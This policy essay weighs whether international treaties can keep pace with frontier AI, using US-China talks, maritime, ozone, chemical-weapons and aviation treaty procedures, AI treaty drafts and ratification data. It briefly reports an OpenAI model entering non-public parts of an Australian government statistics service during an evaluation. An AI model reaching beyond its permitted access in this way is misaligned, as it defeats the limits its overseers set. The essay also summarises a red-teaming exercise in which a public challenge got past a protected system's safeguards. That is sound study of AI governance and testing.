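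No legislature had to vote on any of this, but the governments also left out the details that take longest to negotiate. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents it covered or what should follow an alert. The Tribune column *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* contrasts the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like.

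The missing definition could matter soon. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the incident was not a deliberate attack.

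Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No major military operation was to start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither side put this in a written statement. China's foreign ministry spoke only of preventing risks and keeping AI under human control, and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

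Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and of working with Xi on "moderate regulations" (quoted in Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Three days before that date, Abiri (2026, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*) argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. After two months of quick diplomacy, the two sides had not yet agreed on this, which is the subject of the testing duty.

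### Company pledges and national law

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 went further on content. Trump hosted the heads of technology companies, who pledged to monitor their models internally, have a team verify the monitoring, bring in outside auditors and submit to independent board oversight. Because companies made the pledges, no state had to ratify them. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump effectively conceded that no court could enforce the pledges when he called them "morally binding", as The Indian Express reports.

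National law can be enforced and doesn't require the international steps. The European Union has binding legislation that sorts AI systems by risk. China has registries of algorithms, rules on generative AI and mandatory labels for synthetic content. Governments can move fastest where the executive already has the power to act. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

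But Marchant described the pacing problem as a failing of national law in the first place, so a country that legislates alone avoids only the extra delay that a treaty adds. It also cannot regulate what foreign developers do in their own countries. The Indian Express column notes that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that laws aimed only at Western developers would not affect these models.

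### Replies to the view

Governments can drop voluntary instruments as quickly as they make them. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it only in November 2023, and contacts through it remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In fifteen months, developers can replace their leading AI models more than once.

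A quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI dialogue in the same way, because the two governments run it within their trade consultations. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who see the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of the current goodwill.

A treaty is harder to leave. If it has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention allows a party to withdraw only in limited circumstances, normally after twelve months' notice. A treaty would have made Beijing's refusal to answer the hotline in 2022 a breach that other states could have pointed out, though it would not have forced Beijing to answer. How much that matters depends on whether the enforcement account is right.

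The record of voluntary declarations is also poor. AI100, a Stanford University project that reviews the state of AI, published its first report in five years on 10 November 2026. It found that the declarations from AI summits have neither legal force nor any effect on norms, according to *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The report was equally pessimistic that the leading countries would observe any rules, so it does not endorse treaties either.

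Many governments still want more than pledges. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", an initiative of Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. They asked for mandatory, independent safety tests before deployment and for governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not sign.

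The call shows wide demand for mandatory rules, but it is a voluntary declaration, and the states where most frontier models are built did not join it. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, was more specific about legal form, telling the General Assembly that states should consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", modelled on the UN's work on climate change, and perhaps an institution to set common technical standards.

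A framework convention would leave the demanding duties to later agreements, as the ozone treaties did. Negotiators would not have to define a frontier model at the outset, but the same approach was slow for climate change. The climate convention opened for signature in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding emission targets under it, entered into force only in 2005.

### What would count against the view

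The clearest evidence against this case would be a binding agreement on frontier AI that states concluded and applied within a year of opening talks. The agreement would have to include the United States or China and change what developers do. A binding promise to exchange views would meet the time limit but would not affect the testing duty.

A binding agreement between governments can take effect quickly. The memorandum that created the 1963 hotline entered into force on the day the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. If Washington and Beijing made their incident channel binding in the same way, with a definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one, they would show that making an AI agreement binding does not have to slow it down. An agreement that places duties on companies could still take longer, because most states would need to pass a law first.

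The claim that AI develops too fast for any treaty would also be much weaker if a duty to test or report still covered the most dangerous models two or three years after states wrote it, even if the treaty had been slow to arrive. Effective procedures for amending rules quickly would weaken the claim further.

The absence of an AI treaty is poor evidence that treaties are too slow, because the American government opposes one for other reasons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but a treaty that a leading power opposes would be unlikely even if ratification were quick.

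## The case that treaties can be built to keep pace

Ships, aircraft and industrial chemicals also change faster than parliaments ratify amendments, and governments have designed treaties around this problem since the 1940s. In the usual design, the main text contains the basic duties and changes only through ratification, while an annex contains the technical detail, which the parties can change by a quicker route. An AI treaty could put a duty to test frontier models in its main text and leave the definition of a frontier model and the list of tests to an annex.

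### Amendments that pass unless states object

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, turned to this design because the older method had failed. IMO's *Conventions* explains that under early shipping treaties, an amendment entered into force only after a set share of the parties, usually two thirds, had accepted it. As more states joined a treaty, an amendment could need more acceptances than the treaty had needed. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) six times from 1966 to 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force.

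The 1974 version of SOLAS made a party's silence count for an amendment instead of against it. Under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, IMO sends an adopted amendment to every party, and the parties normally have two years to object, though IMO's safety committee can shorten this to as little as one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it counts as accepted and enters into force six months later. The process generally takes 18 to 24 months, according to IMO.

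Governments used the procedure for a large change after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In December 2002 they adopted a security code for ships and ports, which entered into force in July 2004.

Some drafters have chosen shorter periods. In a maritime convention reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, an amendment to the annex enters into force fifteen months after governments receive the proposal, unless a third of them reject it within twelve months. The amendment does not bind the governments that refuse it.

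Tacit acceptance changes states' obligations to one another but not their domestic law. IMO cannot enforce its conventions, so each government has to write the amendment into its regulations and set the penalties. Under SOLAS, a government that objects to an amendment can avoid being bound by it, and one that accepts it but needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year by giving notice in advance. An AI treaty could copy this exemption. But on the SOLAS timetable, a new list of tests would be eighteen months old when it took effect, and some states would apply it up to a year later.

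### Votes that bind the minority

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can move faster through a procedure called adjustment. A proposal must reach all the parties six months before they meet. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the treaty's depositary sends it out.

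In November 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to bring forward the end of chlorofluorocarbon production in developed countries from 2000 to 1996. The change was expensive for industry, so fast procedures can evidently be used for more than minor details. But an adjustment can only change the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A similar adjustment clause in an AI treaty would let the parties lower a compute threshold by vote. They would still need ratification to regulate something the treaty had left out, such as how companies use a model after its release.

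### A list of chemicals, and a ban that does not depend on it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an annex that lists the chemicals states must declare and open to inspection. Any party can propose a change to the annex, and the convention's executive council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after the head of the treaty organisation announces the approval. Without objections, the process takes about a year. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all the parties, which can vote on it.

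The parties added chemicals to the list for the first time after a March 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, which the annex did not mention. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions that October, and Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, proposed its own. After an objection, the matter went to the conference, where the parties adopted versions of both proposals in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal.

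The gap in the list did less harm than it might have, because the convention's main text bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not the annex lists it. The convention therefore already forbade attacking someone with a Novichok. An AI treaty could similarly forbid the release of any model that its developer knows to be capable of mass harm, and use an annex only to name the models that need routine testing. The general ban would cover a new kind of model while the parties were still updating the annex.

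Governments that had copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's old list of chemicals into their laws had to amend them in 2020, while those whose laws referred to the treaty's annex did not. But many governments had taken years to pass a chemical weapons law in the first place.

### Declaring a difference

The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation explicitly allows for states that cannot keep up. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and a standard takes effect after at least three months unless most member states reject it. Under Article 38, any state that finds it impracticable to comply must notify ICAO. When the council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules has sixty days to report the difference or explain what it intends to do.

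In March 2003 ICAO's council adopted a standard requiring pilots and air traffic controllers on international routes to prove that they could speak and understand the language they use on the radio, usually English. States had five years to comply. Many were not going to be ready, so in 2007 ICAO's members agreed that late states should publish their compliance plans, and urged other states to be flexible for up to three more years.

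A state that reports a difference has met its obligation under Article 38, even though its rules fall short of the standard. But Article 33 obliges other states to recognise its pilots' licences and aircraft certificates only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.

This arrangement would suit a government that is sincere but slow. If its testing agency could not yet run a new evaluation, the government could report this without being in breach, and other governments could keep the untested models out of their markets. But the arrangement would not protect anyone from an untested model that could attack computers in other countries.

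### Applying a treaty before ratification

A quick way to revise an annex does not help before a treaty is ratified, but under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can agree to apply all or part of the treaty provisionally in the meantime.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus in August and under the threat of American air strikes. The convention would not bind Syria for another month, but the government promised to apply it at once, and inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. The threat of force probably explains this speed better than the promise of early application does. A joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that Syria had used sarin again in 2017.

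Applying a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, usually doesn't change domestic law. The trade agreement GATT never formally entered into force. Governments applied it provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995, and they committed to much of it only as far as their existing legislation allowed. They could therefore begin without asking their parliaments to change any laws, but national laws that conflicted with the agreement could stay in force for decades.

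A reservation of this kind may not protect a government. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 but never ratified it. The treaty applied provisionally to signatories only as far as their own laws permitted. In 2014 arbitrators nevertheless ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and Russia fought the award in the courts for years. Because of this case, finance ministries may be wary of applying an AI treaty from the day of signature.

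A government could probably start on the parts of the testing duty that need no new legal powers as soon as it signs the treaty. It could exchange incident reports with other governments, or test models that companies hand over voluntarily. But it could not force a company to hand over a model until the legislature had passed a law.

### Laws that follow an annex

A legislature can write a law that refers to the treaty's annex "as amended" instead of copying it. When the parties change the annex, the duty on companies changes on the same day without another bill. British lawyers call this an ambulatory reference. Since 2015, British ministers have been able to write merchant shipping regulations that refer to an international agreement as modified from time to time.

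The United States has used both a moving and a fixed reference to the Montreal Protocol, as the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, recounted in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). When Congress wrote the protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it defined the protocol to include any adjustments the parties adopt, which need no ratification. In 1997 the parties adjusted the protocol so that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil, by 2005. Congress still passed a law ordering the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to follow the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter.

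Fixing the date gives companies certainty and keeps control within the country, but Congress would presumably have to act again if the parties chose an earlier deadline.

Many lawyers object to moving references because they allow foreign governments to make domestic law. The judges considered this objection in the 2006 case. The protocol allowed methyl bromide after the 2005 deadline for uses the parties agreed were critical. In March 2004 the parties approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States for 2005, of which up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports. They also told each government to take its existing stocks into account.

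The EPA authorised the full amount, although the record suggested that the country held stocks at least as large as its whole allocation. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. It argued that the Clean Air Act required the EPA to follow the protocol, and therefore the conditions that the parties had attached to the exemption.

The judges rejected the claim, holding that the parties' decisions were not law within the meaning of the Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. If the decisions were law, they reasoned, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed a treaty to be changed without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. They imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. If delegates later met and agreed to a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, they said, nobody would think that American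 law had changed.

Within a week, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, remarked on how much attention the passage about delegation was getting. But the judges did not rule that such a delegation would be unconstitutional. They raised the problem as a reason to read the Act in a way that avoided it, and treated the decisions as political commitments for governments to enforce through negotiation. Both sides also agreed that the decisions were not adjustments, which the Act does count as part of the protocol. In a concurring opinion, Judge Edwards called the holding "precise and limited".

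The reasoning also poses a problem for adjustments, because they change a treaty without the Senate's consent. If Congress required developers to obey a compute threshold "as amended" by a treaty body, a company could raise the same objection, and it is uncertain how the Supreme Court would rule.

In the United States, a safer route would be for Congress to authorise a regulator to set the threshold and the tests, and direct it to consider the treaty's annex when doing so. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the executive can carry out international arrangements within the limits of existing statutes. But this route takes time. The EPA turned the parties' decision of March 2004 into a final rule only in December. It had asked for applications in May 2002, more than two and a half years before the growing season they covered.

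### "State of the art" testing

Drafters could avoid many revisions by choosing a standard that keeps up with technical progress. If the treaty required developers to test frontier models according to the state of the art, the duty would cover better tests as evaluators invented them, without amendments to the treaty or the statute. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art".

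The drawback is ambiguity, which Chayes and Chayes describe as one of the innocent causes of non-compliance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses a similar trade-off in the conditions for lifting restrictions on AI. A condition that everyone can verify tends to be a less accurate measure of the risk.

One of his examples suggests how two governments could disagree in good faith about a test. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When anyone could try, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A regulator that had approved the system after the first exercise could claim to have applied the state of the art. A foreign government could reply that a public challenge was the state of the art, and the treaty would not settle which was right.

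Such disputes would also weaken enforcement, since the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the parties can tell when someone has cheated. One remedy is for a technical body to publish tests that count as state of the art until it replaces them. Developers that passed would be presumed to comply, and developers that preferred another method would have to show that it was at least as good. This brings back something like an annex, but experts could revise it without any legislature's approval.

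### Revision clauses in AI treaty proposals

Researchers have already drafted rules of this kind for AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP.

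They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose to limit computation as a proxy. They also expect to revise the limits, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same computation each year.

The proposed procedure is much quicker than the ones for shipping, ozone and chemical weapons. The head of a technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and each could veto any change. The council could also amend the treaty itself by consensus. Other parties could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not block an amendment.

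Every other state would therefore accept in advance whatever Washington and Beijing later agreed on. Parliaments that have trouble with tacit acceptance would have more trouble with this. American senators might object too, since the president's representative could agree to amendments that the Senate never saw.

An immediate change would also be hard to implement under domestic law. Each party would promise not to permit any training run above the threshold, which is a duty of result. If the threshold fell overnight while a company was halfway through a run that the new limit forbade, the company's government would be in breach until it found a legal way to stop the run.

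The draft contains a partial solution. Runs above the lower threshold could begin only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and the technical body could order a run to pause. If a state passed one law requiring companies to obey these decisions, inspectors could apply each new threshold without further legislation. This is probably the most useful idea in the draft for a state that wants to stay in compliance.

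The initial deadlines would be much harder to meet. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party would have to find every cluster of AI chips above the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, move it into declared facilities and submit a register. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government might use its power to take private property in return for compensation. A state that began drafting its law on the day the treaty entered into force would almost certainly miss the deadline, so the treaty would suit only governments that had legislated beforehand. The staged plan that Scher and colleagues propose would give governments some time for this, since it begins with joint declarations and exchanges of information.

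Finke worries more that the restrictions could outlast the danger. He assumes the NATO countries and China have agreed to a compute limit, and asks how they should relax it. He recommends that the agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

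A fixed term prevents an obsolete treaty from staying in force. But if states took two years after entry into force to pass their laws and staff their agencies, a five-year agreement would lack working enforcement for much of its term. Finke adds that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the remaining time to prepare for a rapid expansion.

The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. The draft by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration and requires twelve months' notice. Finke would allow a party to leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long, so the parties could respond in time if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. About 72 percent of the 86 agreements in a study he cites have longer notice periods.

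### When governments disagree

The IMO's attempt to regulate greenhouse gases shows that a fast procedure helps little when governments disagree about the rule. Its Net-Zero Framework combines stricter standards for marine fuel with a price on emissions. According to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), governments intended to add it as a new chapter to an annex of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. This would let it pass by tacit acceptance. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reported an expected wait of sixteen months between adoption and entry into force.

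Governments approved the draft in April 2025 and met in October to adopt it. A group led by the United States pushed for a delay, the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against the framework's supporters, and the meeting adjourned without a decision. Another week of talks in November 2026 produced no agreed text. Several delegations now argued that a scheme with mandatory payments did not belong in the annex, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

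Carbon Brief's *UPDATED* (2026) reported that governments approved a compromise in early December 2026 that weakens the measures. They can adopt the rules in 2027 at the earliest. If they did so in January, the rules would enter into force in May 2028, three years after the first approval. Tacit acceptance speeds up only the steps after adoption, and governments would already have spent more than a year and a half deciding whether to adopt the rules.

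Fast amendment has worked best where governments already agreed on the aim. Few opposed safer ports or better radio English in principle, and even Russia and the West agreed on a list of nerve agents that they had all promised never to use. The ozone adjustments are the best counterexample, since they imposed costs on companies, but the parties had already agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons and in 1992 only had to agree on an earlier date.

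Changing the computation threshold in an AI treaty could prevent a company from training its next model, even though the threshold would look like a technical detail. If one country's developers needed more computation than another's to reach the same capability, a lower threshold would also favour the second country. The disadvantaged countries would have the same reasons to resist that oil producers had at IMO. Under the draft treaty, a veto in Washington or Beijing would bring back the old threshold after thirty days.

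A government that is outvoted, or expects to be, can also leave the treaty. Withdrawals from security treaties are uncommon. Finke notes that North Korea is the only state to have used the exit clause of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the treaty ended, because it restrained only the United States and Russia. An AI treaty with a hundred parties would be almost as fragile if two of them built nearly all the frontier models.

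Scher and colleagues try to deter withdrawal by requiring a departing state to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable, during the year of notice. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. The United States and China would have to accept the requirement at the start, when each might still expect to be the one that wanted to leave.

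## How long ratification takes, and why

Even if a treaty is designed to keep pace with AI development, governments first have to ratify it. Some treaties have entered into force within weeks, while others are still not in force after decades. Researchers have measured this delay for many treaties, nearly all of them on subjects other than AI.

### Averages and yearly chances

Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, studied 61 environmental treaties that were adopted after 1972 and had entered into force by 1992. For 31 European parties, including the European Community, the average time from a treaty's adoption until it bound the party was 4.16 years.

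Western democracies and the one-party states of Eastern Europe took about the same time to ratify treaties. The average was 4.25 years for the European Community's group and 4.13 years for Eastern Europe, and the difference was not significant. Korula had expected a difference because of the West's parliamentary debates, but she suggests that rival interests inside the communist bureaucracies caused about as much delay. The subject of the treaty made more difference. Treaties on the atmosphere took an average of 2.5 years, while those on river and marine pollution took 5.2.

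These averages are too optimistic a guide to new treaties, because Korula counted only treaties that had entered into force. They leave out the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments adopted in 1982 and which was still not in force in June 1992. However, many treaties impose a waiting period after ratification, so her measure somewhat overstates the time that governments themselves took.

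The yearly chance of ratification is the share of states still outside a treaty at the start of a year that join it during that year, so it accounts for states that never ratify. In a dataset of 255 environmental treaties that opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000, it was about 2 percent in each of a treaty's early years. At that rate, about nine of every 100 states join within five years. The chance then falls to about 1 percent a year, and to almost nothing after fifteen years, so a state that does not join early will probably never join.

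The 2 percent is an average over all states, including many with little interest in a particular treaty. France and Germany had each ratified 132 of the 255 treaties by the end of 2000, but the United States had ratified only 74 and China 50. A treaty on frontier models would depend mainly on the United States and China.

Ratification times also vary greatly from treaty to treaty. *Environmental ratification moves* (2024) compares the ratification dates of 51 environmental treaties up to October 2023. The median time from adoption to ratification was 328 days for the Paris Agreement on climate change and 4,812 days, or about thirteen years, for a 1997 convention on shared rivers. A few very late ratifications distort a median less than an average, but these medians leave out states that never ratified, so they too make the process look faster than it was.

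The old figures may not fit an AI treaty, and it is hard to know whether they are too high or too low. Elsig and Milewicz found in *The Politics of Treaty Signature* that states were 43 to 45 percent more likely to ratify a security treaty than an environmental one, so an AI treaty that governments saw as protecting their security might move faster than Korula's average. But Korula also cites an earlier study of 33 environmental agreements, which took 5.8 years to ratify on average, and longer where they affected business interests, probably because companies organised against them. A treaty that required testing of frontier models might be slow for the same reason, because the duty would fall on some of the world's richest companies. Four years is a reasonable first guess for such a treaty, but one year or ten would also be consistent with the evidence.

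### Why signing is easier

Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 to see whether states that took a larger part in the negotiations were more likely to join. They measured participation by the number of diplomats each state sent. For 13 prominent treaties with attendance records, each extra delegate made a state between 1.5 and 5.3 percent more likely to sign. The size of the delegation had no reliable effect on ratification.

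One explanation is that diplomats who helped write a treaty want their governments to accept it, and feel bound by the concessions they exchanged with colleagues. After signature, the treaty passes to legislators, parties and interest groups who took no part in those exchanges. A hundred delegates at an AI summit would therefore be a good sign that governments will sign a treaty, but little indication of what their parliaments would do afterwards.

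Domestic obstacles are easier to see in bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. The texts of these treaties are much alike, so differences in delay come mostly from the countries. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) examined 2,595 of them from 1959 to 2007. About half of all such treaties entered into force within two years of signature, but a fifth of the sample were not in force by 2007, including one that France and Chad had signed in 1960.

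Haftel and Thompson scored each country's constitution from zero, where the legislature has no vote, to three, where a treaty needs more than a simple majority, as in the United States. They gave each treaty the higher of the two partners' scores. Their model predicted that almost every treaty would be in force within five years if neither partner needed a vote, but only about half would be if one partner needed a majority in two houses.

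Countries with larger economies ratified faster, and so did countries that had ratified most of their earlier treaties. Haftel and Thompson think that governments with more staff are better at spotting opposition before they sign, especially in the partner country. Even so, American negotiators told them that failures to ratify usually came as a surprise. The United States and Russia signed an investment treaty in 1992, and the Senate soon approved it. The Russian parliament, where the oil lobby opposed the treaty, had still not approved it almost twenty years later.

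The causes of delay have not changed much in a century. Korula summarises a list that a League of Nations committee drew up between the world wars. Treaties waited because government departments were slow, parliaments were short of time, and officials found problems only after signature. Some treaties required new laws or spending, and some did not interest the states that had signed them. Like explanations of late compliance, the list includes both inability and choice.

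Governments have another reason to delay ratification when a treaty has many parties. Haftel and Thompson point out that a leader can take credit for signing while expecting other states to prevent the treaty from entering into force. States can also delay ratification together to win concessions from those that have already ratified. A country with a leading AI developer could do either, and it would be in a strong position because a testing treaty would protect the others much less without it.

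### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Work on the Framework Convention began in 2019. The Council of Europe adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and opened it for signature on 5 September. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other states signed that day. Eunews reported that the organisation's secretary general at the time, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped ratifications would follow "quickly".

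More than two years later, on 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, one ratification (by the EU, that May), and no date of entry into force. When it ratified, the EU declared that it would apply the convention's duties to companies through its AI Act, so it did not need a new law for them first.

The convention needs four more ratifications, three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has signed but is not a member state, and none of its 27 members has signed separately. Unless more states sign, the three will have to come from fifteen other European signatories, which include the United Kingdom, Ukraine and San Marino. If those four ratifications had come in December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027, almost three years after its adoption.

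Some websites state that the convention is already in force. Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, includes an August 2025 update saying that the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The update lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The Dutch Treaty Database shows no ratification by any of the three, and France has not signed.

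One ratification in two years is about what the old yearly chance would predict for 21 states, but signatories ought to do better because they have already shown an interest in the treaty. Slow procedures at the Council of Europe don't explain the result, since another of its conventions was ratified much faster. That convention, which sets up a commission to decide claims for war damage in Ukraine, opened for signature in December 2025, and nine states and the EU had ratified it by 15 September 2026, according to European Pravda's *Нидерланды ратифицировали конвенцию о компенсационной комиссии для Украины* (2026). European governments can evidently ratify within months when they consider a subject urgent.

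Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) discusses why governments have been more cautious about AI. The routine work of domestic approval is part of the reason. Another is that entry into force would start regular meetings of the parties, who would interpret the convention and monitor how states carried it out. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but has so far served mainly to express support. Governments gained a reputation for backing AI rules when they signed, and ratifying would bring them scrutiny.

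Governments have probably been slow to ratify the convention more from a lack of urgency than from fear of its demands. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes its principles as flexible and notes that it exempts most private-sector activity. Few governments would have to confront their AI companies to ratify it. Its slow progress is a limited guide to a testing treaty, because governments might negotiate that treaty in alarm and its duties would be much heavier.

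China's World AI Cooperation Organization has moved faster with a different kind of agreement, under which members are to share technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint projects. The founding agreement was ready for signature in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the Russian government accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) on the Russian business site Klerk.ru. This took just over four months, but Russia did not have to place any duty on its developers.

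### Why some treaties took weeks

Three well-known treaties entered into force within seven months of opening for signature, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has waited for thirty years.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Ratifications required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom |
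| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | Any three states |
| Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | 4 November 2016 | 55 parties producing 55 percent of emissions |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | 44 named states |
| Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence | 5 September 2024 | Not in force | Five, three of them Council of Europe members |

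A shock preceded two of the quick treaties. Talks on a test ban had gone on for years when the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following July, American, Soviet and British negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. The US Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

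The notification convention followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, which the Soviet government did not announce until Sweden had detected the radiation. The convention requires a state to warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. Experts drafted it that summer, and states could accept it by signature alone. Although the duty is simple, the United States took two years to ratify the convention, which entered into force in the meantime.

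Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping backed the Paris Agreement, and their countries joined it together in September 2016, though no single disaster had prompted it. The agreement's supporters wanted it in force before the US presidential election that November. The agreement lets each government set its own emissions target and does not legally oblige it to meet that target, so many states could ratify without first passing new laws.

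All three treaties had strong support from leaders and needed little new regulation of companies. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Bill Clinton was the first to sign, had the same advantages but is still not in force, although more than 170 states have ratified it. The delay comes from its rule for entry into force. The negotiators required ratification by 44 listed states with nuclear reactors, so that no country able to build a bomb could stay outside, but this gave each of the 44 a veto. In 1999 the US Senate voted 48 to 51 on the treaty, which needed 67 votes. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

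A shock has less effect on ratification when a treaty requires states to change their law. In 1999 the UN adopted a convention that obliges states to make the financing of terrorism a crime. Elsig and Milewicz recount that the number of signatories rose from 42 to 131 in the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but ratification was slow in many of those states. The convention still entered into force in April 2002, because it needed only 22 ratifications.

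Four or five treaties are too few to show what makes ratification quick, but they suggest which AI treaties could enter into force quickly. A duty to warn other governments of a serious AI incident resembles the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and leaders frightened by a real incident might bring it into force within months. A duty to test AI systems is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also covers the activities of private companies. That convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997.

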